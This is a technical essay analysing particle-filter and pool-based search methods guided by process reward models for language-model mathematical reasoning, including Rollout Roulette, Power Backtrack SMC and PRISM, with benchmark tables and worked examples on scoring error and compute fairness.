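Subpool selection draws a random subset of the pool and extends the eight highest-scoring entries in it. The subset size is the pool size times the average PRM score, with a minimum of eight. In the eight-path example, the first round extends all eight paths whatever their scores. If the second scores are accurate, the pool then has 16 entries with an average score of 0.45, so the subset has only eight entries and the choice is completely random. Early scores therefore have almost no influence, which is appropriate when they are unreliable.

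Later on, the influence of the scores depends on their average. If the pool has 88 entries and 30 of them outrank a viable path, the path gets another turn in roughly one round in twelve when the average score is 0.3, but in less than one in a million when it is 0.7. A PRM that overrates everything therefore makes the search almost greedy again, even though the path is still in the pool.

Power Backtrack SMC draws from the pool by weight instead. Its target gives each partial solution a probability proportional to (model probability) × (score)^β, where the exponent β changes from round to round. The weights account for whether an entry could be in the pool as a new continuation, as a survivor from earlier rounds, or both. Tran and colleagues prove that the weighted pool approaches this target as N grows. The target is built from PRM scores, so the theorem does not guarantee correct answers.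 Survivors are also drawn at random by weight, so a low-scoring entry can disappear for good, which cannot happen under subpool selection.

They tested both rules with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Paths | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 32 | 52.6 | 24,900 |
| Beam search | 32 | 52.1 | 35,300 |
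| Ordinary filter, latest set only | 16 | 49.1 | 13,600 |
| Same filter with the pool | 8 | 52.3 | 17,600 |
| Filter with powered scores, latest set only | 16 | 51.1 | 17,400 |
| Same filter with the pool (Power Backtrack SMC) | 8 | 53.8 | 17,300 |
| Highest scores in the whole pool | 8 | 51.6 | 18,500 |
| Subpool selection | 8 | 54.7 | 16,300 |

The two filters with powered scores give the fairest test of going back because they generated the same amount of text, and there the pool added 2.7 points. The pool added 3.2 points to the ordinary filter but took 29 percent more tokens, so part of that gain may come from the extra text. Subpool selection beat taking the highest scores in the whole pool by three points and used fewer tokens, which suggests that keeping old paths helps little unless the program sometimes ignores the ranking.

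The advantage over best-of-N did not hold on AIME 2024, where best-of-32 solved 20.7 percent of problems, subpool selection 20.0 percent and Power Backtrack SMC 19.3 percent, though the two pool methods used less text. Going back also takes extra computation, because the program keeps only the words and the score, so the language model must process the old text again. On MATH500 the methods still gave better accuracy for the same running time.

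The pool prevents the permanent loss of a viable path, and it protects against lineage collapse because early branches remain available. It can also help when the first few samples from a path include no viable next step, since the program can return to that point and sample again. But the pool starts with the eight first steps and does not include the problem with no steps written. If all eight take route B, which happens in 10 percent of runs, the program never writes another first step.

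## Sampling from a distribution versus finding one correct answer

Tran and colleagues proved that their weighted pool approaches a target distribution, then judged it by counting correct answers. Most work that brings particle filters to language models makes the same switch. It relies on an argument by analogy, which has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A process score acts like a measurement. It informs the program about a path as a bearing informs a tracker about its target.
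2. A program that samples the target distribution well produces correct answers.
3. Therefore a better filter makes a better reasoner.

Each premise is only partly true, and the experiments support the conclusion for some models and budgets but not for others.

### Scores as measurements

*Rollout Roulette*, in which Puri and colleagues presented their filter, states the analogy most exactly. A real bearing measurement could have come out differently, but this filter assumes that every step of every problem was accepted, with no observation from outside the program. Paths differ only in the probability of acceptance that the PRM assigns them.

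The mathematics of the filter remains valid because Bayes' rule works with any probabilities, but the filter approaches the distribution defined by the PRM's scores. In the eight-path example, the misleading first scores give route A a share of one in seven. Even if a perfect filter draws a path from that distribution and the model finishes it, the answer is correct 15.7 percent of the time, against 20 percent for the model on its own.

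Puri and colleagues also state a theorem that, averaged over runs, the filter's weighted share of correct answers equals the share under the distribution that the PRM defines. The theorem doesn't guarantee accurate answers if the PRM is wrong, and as printed it is slightly too strong. The general theorem that Feng and colleagues rely on applies to weighted totals before they are divided by the sum of the weights. Dividing introduces a small bias, which is why, in the digit example of Golowich and colleagues, eight paths with perfect scores produced 64.7 percent 1s when the target had 66.7 percent.

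Successive scores also lack the independence of successive bearings, because the PRM reads the same early steps each time. If n scores have errors of equal size and each pair of errors has a correlation of r, their average is only as accurate as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent scores. Ten scores with r = 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and ten with r = 0.9 are worth 1.1. With r = 0.9, even a thousand scores are worth no more than 1.11.

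Nobody seems to have measured r for a PRM directly, but one finding suggests that it is high. Cheshmi and colleagues found that the scores of unfinished steps closely tracked the scores of the completed steps, so the second score adds little to the first. Two scores can also agree because both are right, so this finding doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from shared errors.

If step scores were independent measurements, multiplying them would be the correct way to combine them, and theory suggests this as the default. *Rollout Roulette* (Puri et al.) compares the product with the lowest score, the last score, and a single score that the PRM gives to the whole partial answer. Accuracy improved most with the number of paths when the single score was used. This would be expected if the step scores mostly repeat one another, though it may also reflect how that PRM was trained.

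### A faithful sample and a correct answer

If the final reward is exact, the target distribution contains only correct solutions, so a program that samples it perfectly is always right. But a program can always be right without sampling the target accurately. For example, if a problem has two correct proofs with target probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, a program that always returns the less likely one is never wrong, yet its total variation error is 0.75. Bounds on that error therefore guarantee more than a user needs, which helps explain why they require hundreds of thousands of paths.

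The bounds also ignore variety within a run, which users do need, because they concern a single path from the final set, averaged over many runs. Suppose one filter ends each run with eight independent paths, each correct with probability 0.3. A second filter's eight paths all descend from one ancestor, and they are all correct in 40 percent of runs and all wrong in the rest. A program that returns a random path does better with the second filter, at 40 percent against 30, but a program with a reliable checker does much better with the first, whose final set contains a correct path in 94 percent of runs, against 40 percent for the second.

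Published gains do not always make clear whether single paths became more accurate or runs became more likely to contain a correct path. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* reports that a filter guided by the model's own certainty raised accuracy on the hardest AIME problems by 6.1 points on average. This figure measures single-path accuracy, on which the collapsed set scores higher, so it does not show that a run became more likely to contain a correct path.

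### When the scorer also picks the answer

In the main experiments of Puri and colleagues and of Golowich and colleagues, the PRM that guides the filter also picks the final answer, taking the one it scores highest. To be chosen, a path that the PRM underrates must therefore survive the search and then get the highest score from the same PRM.

Suppose the PRM in the eight-path example scores every finished route B solution above every finished route A solution, but within route B scores correct solutions above incorrect ones. The table compares the PRM's biased choice with a reliable checker's choice after one round of pruning on the misleading first scores.

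| Method | Success with a reliable checker | Success when the biased PRM chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, no pruning | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Particle filter | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Beam of four | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The order reverses, with beam search ending ten points ahead of best-of-8 because it finishes eight route B solutions instead of six. It drops both good paths, but the PRM would never have selected them. Beam search can therefore beat best-of-N on a benchmark even when it prunes many good paths prematurely. Likewise, a remedy that rescues good paths can appear to have no benefit until a different judge makes the final choice.

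### Golowich and colleagues on MATH500 and AIME

Golowich and colleagues compared the two methods problem by problem as well as by average accuracy, running each method 100 times on every problem. They used a Qwen2.5 model with about a billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the scorer, and 32 paths. The filter scored and resampled after every 64 tokens on MATH500 and every 128 on AIME. It cut each block back to the last full stop or line break because the PRM gave unreliable scores to text that stopped mid-expression.

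The filter was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of MATH500 problems, and the results for AIME 2024 and 2025 were similar. This is stronger evidence than a better average, which the filter could achieve while doing harm on many problems. The count includes ties, such as problems that both methods always solve. With 100 runs, the difference between two accuracies near 50 percent has a standard error of about seven points, so the result for any one problem is uncertain, but chance would not produce differences in the same direction on most problems.

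In a second experiment, Golowich and colleagues compared their theorem's prediction with accuracy. The theorem predicts a larger sampling error when D, the measure of scoring error in their bound, is larger. They varied D on ten MATH500 problems using a parameter λ that controls the sharpness of the scores. Raising λ pushes every score further from one half. With λ = 4, a score of 0.7 becomes 0.97 and a score of 0.4 becomes 0.16. They measured how often a random path from the final set was correct.

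Larger values of D often went with higher accuracy, the opposite of what the theory suggests. Golowich and colleagues suspect that sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also make the filter miss some kinds of correct solution, and that these misses make D very large.

In an invented example, a model starts a problem in one of three ways. It takes a common sound route 30 percent of the time and an unusual sound route 10 percent of the time, and both have a value of 0.5. The other 60 percent of the time it makes a flawed start, with a value of 0.1. The PRM scores the common route at 0.7, the unusual route at 0.3 and the flawed start at 0.4, so it correctly ranks the common route first but wrongly ranks the unusual one below the flawed start.

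| Sharpness λ | Share of the common route | Share of the unusual route | Share of flawed starts | D | Chance that a path succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (scores ignored) | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 44% | 6% | 50% | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 74% | 1% | 25% | 4.1 | 0.40 |

Sharpening the scores makes D nine times larger, but it also makes the path a third more likely to succeed. Nearly all of the increase in D comes from the unusual route, which should hold 19 percent of the paths but ends up with less than one percent. The user loses nothing, because the common route leads to the same answer.

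Sharpening lowers the chance of success when the PRM ranks the only good route below the bad one. In the eight-path example, λ = 4 would lower a path's chance from 15.7 to 12.1 percent. The sweep therefore suggests that on most of the ten problems the PRM ranked at least one kind of good beginning above the bad ones. Ten problems is a small sample, and the result might differ on harder problems or if the program returned its best path instead of a random one.

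### A goal based on covering part of the target

Golowich and colleagues conclude that the theory needs a goal that requires a filter to cover only some portion of the target distribution, but they leave the details open. (The coverage factor C in their bound is a different quantity.) One option is to pick any family of correct solutions and require that, at every step, the beginnings of those solutions keep at least a fixed share c of the distribution that the scores define. The filter would be allowed to lose other correct solutions.

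The number of paths then depends on c. If a family has a share of 0.1, a single round of 32 independent draws misses it only 3 percent of the time, however badly the PRM scores the other families. In the three-way example, the common route satisfies the requirement, and its share grows from 44 to 74 percent as the scores sharpen, in line with the accuracy.

Under this weaker goal, a good PRM would only need to reliably recognise at least one approach that the model can carry out, whereas D penalises a PRM for undervaluing any correct approach. The definition of harmful pruning would also be less strict, because dropping the last path of a good family matters little if another good family survives. The eight-path example is a failure under either definition, since route B rarely succeeds.

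### Rollout Roulette

*Rollout Roulette* (NeurIPS 2025) contains the best-known evidence that random resampling beats deterministic search. Puri and colleagues gave every method a budget of 32 solutions per problem and used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B throughout. Each table cell shows the percentage of MATH500 problems solved, then the number solved out of 30 on AIME 2024.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
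|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, most probable tokens | 54.4 / 1 | 70.0 / 3 | 79.6 / 5 |
| Majority vote | 61.0 / 2 | 79.6 / 6 | 84.0 / 4 |
| Best-of-N | 67.8 / 1 | 81.8 / 4 | 82.6 / 5 |
| Weighted best-of-N | 69.2 / 2 | 82.6 / 4 | 83.0 / 5 |
| Beam search | 76.2 / 5 | 83.0 / 4 | 86.9 / 7 |
| Beam search in separate subtrees (DVTS) | 76.6 / 4 | 82.8 / 5 | 84.6 / 6 |
| Particle filter | 79.3 / 6 | 84.6 / 7 | 87.7 / 10 |

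The filter came first in every column. Its lead over ordinary beam search on MATH500 is about 15 problems for the first model, 8 for the second and 4 for the third. A gap of four problems in 500 could easily be sampling noise. The filter's lead over weighted best-of-N is larger, at 10.1, 2.0 and 4.7 points, but beam search also achieves much of that gain. Most of the gain on MATH500 therefore comes from using intermediate scores, and a smaller part from resampling at random.

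Puri and colleagues claim a "4–16x better scaling rate" than deterministic search in their abstract. The number is a ratio of budgets: to match the accuracy that the filter reached with 8 solutions, DVTS needed 32 with Llama-3.2-1B and 128 with Llama-3.1-8B. Such ratios are larger when accuracy rises slowly with the budget. If each doubling of the budget adds one point, a four-point lead gives a sixteenfold ratio, but the same lead gives only a twofold ratio if each doubling adds four points. They chose DVTS for the comparison as the "next best" competitor, although ordinary beam search did better than DVTS on MATH500 with both mathematics models.

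The paper also emphasises that small models overtake large ones. An article in Red Hat Research Quarterly makes the stronger claim that small open models can compete with proprietary frontier models. The paper's comparison models are GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from 2024. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B passes GPT-4o's 76.2 percent on MATH500 with the filter, but it also does so with plain best-of-32 and with a majority vote, so the comparison gives little evidence about the effect of filtering.

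Tests on two other problem sets used Llama-3.1-8B and the same mathematics PRM. On 150 questions about financial documents, the filter scored 70.3 percent and the best competing method, majority vote, scored 68.7 percent, a difference of two or three questions. On 325 chemistry questions, the filter scored 84.2 percent and best-of-N scored 80.9 percent. The chemistry result is more convincing and suggests that a PRM trained on mathematics can help somewhat in another quantitative field.

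### Why studies disagree about best-of-N

Cinquin and colleagues used the same PRM and the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct model as Puri and colleagues, and found no search that beat best-of-N. They did not test a particle filter, so their results do not contradict Puri and colleagues' results on random resampling. Beam search, however, was 4.3 points ahead of best-of-N on MATH500 in Puri and colleagues' study and 0.8 points behind on average in Cinquin and colleagues' study. Random resampling cannot explain this difference, since neither beam search uses it.

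Part of the explanation is probably the choice of problems. MATH500 resembles the PRM's training data, but many of the 23 sets that Cinquin and colleagues averaged over do not. The scores predicted success less well on most of those less similar sets.

In the eight-path example, a filter loses the better route in 29 percent of runs, but with 32 paths in the same proportions, it loses that route in less than one percent. More paths also affect best-of-N, because the PRM has more chances to pick a candidate it scored too highly by chance. When best-of-N makes a poor final choice, a search compared with it looks better. In *Rollout Roulette*, best-of-32 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 82.6 percent, below the 84.0 percent of a majority vote. In the best-of-8 runs of Cinquin and colleagues, the PRM beat the vote by 1.3 points.

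Results also depend on the scorer and on how the program combines its scores. Puri and colleagues tried several PRMs on 100 MATH500 problems and found that EurusPRM-Stage2 did poorly with few paths but caught up with the best at larger budgets. Researchers who tested it with eight paths would have rated it lower than those who used 64.

Differences in counting costs make all this hard to untangle.

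| Study | Paths | What the comparison held equal | Search against best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues | 32 | Number of solutions | Filter 2 to 10 points ahead on MATH500 |
| Golowich and colleagues | 32 | Number of paths | Filter level or ahead on most problems |
| Cinquin and colleagues | Beam of 4, best-of-8 | Nothing, but they report tokens | Beam 0.8 points behind, with 2.6 times the text |
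| Tran and colleagues | Filter of 16, best-of-32 | Nothing, but they report tokens | Ordinary filter 3.5 points behind, with 45 percent less text |

### Comparison at equal compute

A filter and best-of-N can use the same number of paths but very different amounts of compute, because a filter calls the PRM many times per path and best-of-N calls it once. In the MATH500 runs of Golowich and colleagues, a solution of the maximum length, 2,048 tokens, goes through 32 rounds of scoring. They describe the PRM calls as the main bottleneck, which is why they score blocks of tokens instead of single tokens.

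The size of the difference depends on the software. Suppose a model with 1.5 billion parameters writes 1,024 tokens per path and a PRM with 7 billion scores the text every 64 tokens. The work per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. If the PRM stores its computations and reads each token only once, the filter does about as much work as best-of-N. If it reads the text again from the beginning each time, it processes 8,704 tokens per path instead of 1,024, and the filter does about seven times as much work. A filter with 32 paths should then compete with best-of-230. (Running time differs less, since a PRM reads many tokens in parallel while a generator writes them one by one.)

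A fair test would fix the total compute, including the PRM's, and let each method use it as well as it can. Best-of-N would then sample more solutions, and majority voting would sample even more because it needs no PRM. Bi and colleagues came close to this when they compared votes at equal compute and found that pruning helped GPT-OSS-20B. Most claims for particle filters have not been tested this way. Most papers also tune the new method's settings more than the baseline's, for example by trying several ways of combining scores.

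### PRISM

Few tests of these ideas use a model that writes long reasoning before it answers. Sharma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, used gpt-oss-20b for theirs. The method borrows the machinery of particle filters and applies it to complete solutions:

1. The model writes ten solutions.
2. The same model, with a prompt that asks it to check each step, acts as the PRM, and a fixed rule turns its comments into a score between 0 and 1.
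3. The program raises each score to the power 1.25 to get a weight. If the ESS is below 5, it resamples, but no solution may take more than three of the ten places.
4. The model rewrites each solution with the help of the comments, and about one rewrite in ten tries a different approach. The program accepts a rewrite with a higher score, and accepts one with a lower score with probability (new score / old score)^1.25.
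5. After five rounds of scoring, resampling and rewriting, the program adds up the scores of the solutions that share an answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

The program never scores an unfinished solution, so it cannot prune unfinished paths prematurely. It can still discard a complete solution that a rewrite would have repaired. Sharma and colleagues note that the acceptance rule is not an exact Metropolis–Hastings step, because nobody can compute the probability that the model would propose a given rewrite. The method therefore samples from no known distribution and aims only to find a correct answer. The exponent of 1.25 also sharpens the scores, unlike tempering, which flattens them.

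The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, and the estimated token cost. HMMT is a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. The test used 120 of the GPQA Diamond questions.

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, gpt-oss-20b | 58.9 | 44.4 | 59.7 | $0.08 |
| One attempt, gpt-oss-120b | 77.8 | 68.9 | 69.7 | $0.20 |
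| Majority vote of ten | 76.7 | 58.9 | 65.8 | $0.87 |
| Vote of the same ten weighted by PRM score | 77.8 | 59.7 | 64.7 | $1.01 |
| Recursive Self-Aggregation, majority vote | 87.8 | 77.8 | 68.6 | $4.03 |
| PRISM, vote weighted by PRM score | 90.0 | 75.4 | 71.4 | $6.76 |

Recursive Self-Aggregation, the strongest competing method, repeatedly has the model combine several solutions into a new one. *PRISM* solved two more problems than this method in 90 attempts on AIME 2025 and did slightly worse on HMMT, and it cost more on both. It beat the majority vote by a wide margin but cost nearly eight times as much. The same money would have bought a vote among about 80 solutions, or 34 attempts by gpt-oss-120b, the larger model that PRISM outperforms, but the table includes neither.

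The cleanest test of the scores compares an unweighted vote among the first ten solutions with one weighted by PRM score. Weighting gained about one point on each of the mathematics contests and lost one on the science questions, so the scorer alone barely helped to choose an answer. The improvement came from the later rounds, but the main results do not separate the effect of resampling from that of rewriting with step-by-step comments. Across problems, the number of accepted rewrites correlated only weakly with the improvement in the share of correct solutions (0.15 on AIME, 0.17 on GPQA and 0.02 on HMMT), so a higher score was a weak sign of a correct answer.

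The scores also produced severe weight degeneracy. In the first round the effective sample size (ESS) was between 2.4 and 3.3 out of 10, and without the limit of three places a single solution would have taken all ten places in 13 to 32 percent of cases. By the last round the ESS had risen above 8. Sharma and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that the set had stabilized. But the rewriting aims to satisfy the same model that gives the scores, so scores would rise and even out whether or not the answers were right. Tests with Qwen3 models are more encouraging on this point. A generator with 1.7 billion parameters did better with a checker of 14 or 30 billion than with one of its own size, as one would expect if score quality limits the method.

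*PRISM* does best where few of the first ten solutions are correct. On such GPQA problems, methods that steer the solutions towards the majority answer usually settled on a wrong one, while PRISM kept substantially more accuracy. Voting fails on these problems and a good path is easiest to lose, so this result is more relevant to premature pruning than the overall averages.

### Small models and strong ones

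Nearly all the direct evidence comes from small open models on school and competition mathematics. The main tests in *Rollout Roulette* ran the filter on models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the largest model in the appendix has 24 billion. With 64 solutions per problem, the filter raised Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500 by 32.8 points over a single attempt, Mistral-Small-24B by 14.2 and phi-4 by 3.8. These gains include any improvement that best-of-64 alone would have produced, and they shrink as the single attempt gets better because a stronger model has less to gain on a fixed set of problems.

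The strongest models of late 2026 reason at length and correct their own mistakes along the way, and none of these experiments used one. Their ability to recover changes the arithmetic of pruning. If the scores are perfect, one round of resampling raises the average value of the paths from m to

m × (1 + CV²),

where CV is the coefficient of variation of the values. In the eight-path example, this takes the average from 0.20 to 0.35. Now suppose that half of a model's beginnings are worth 0.65 and half 0.45, which is about the gap that a wrong beginning caused in the reasoning models of *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models*. Perfect scores would raise the average only from 0.55 to 0.57. Dropping the wrong path would also cost little, because the paths are nearly as good as one another. For a model that recovers easily, early pruning mostly saves tokens.

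*Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* sorts problems by difficulty, measured as the fraction of a batch of solutions that is correct. If the fraction is sizeable, the task is to choose well among finished solutions. If it is small but not zero, resampling can concentrate compute on the rare good paths. If it is close to zero, the model starts from a wrong assumption every time, and more paths of the same kind do not help. The method estimates which case applies from how uncertain the model is near the end of its solutions, without knowing the answers. A stronger model moves many problems into the first group, but people then give it harder ones.

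On those harder problems, the values of different beginnings may differ greatly. If one beginning in a hundred contains the necessary idea and has a value of 0.5, and the rest have a value of zero, perfect scores would raise the average value of a path a hundredfold. But a set of 32 paths contains that beginning only 28 percent of the time, and a PRM is also most likely to misjudge an unusual idea, since its training data would contain few examples of it.
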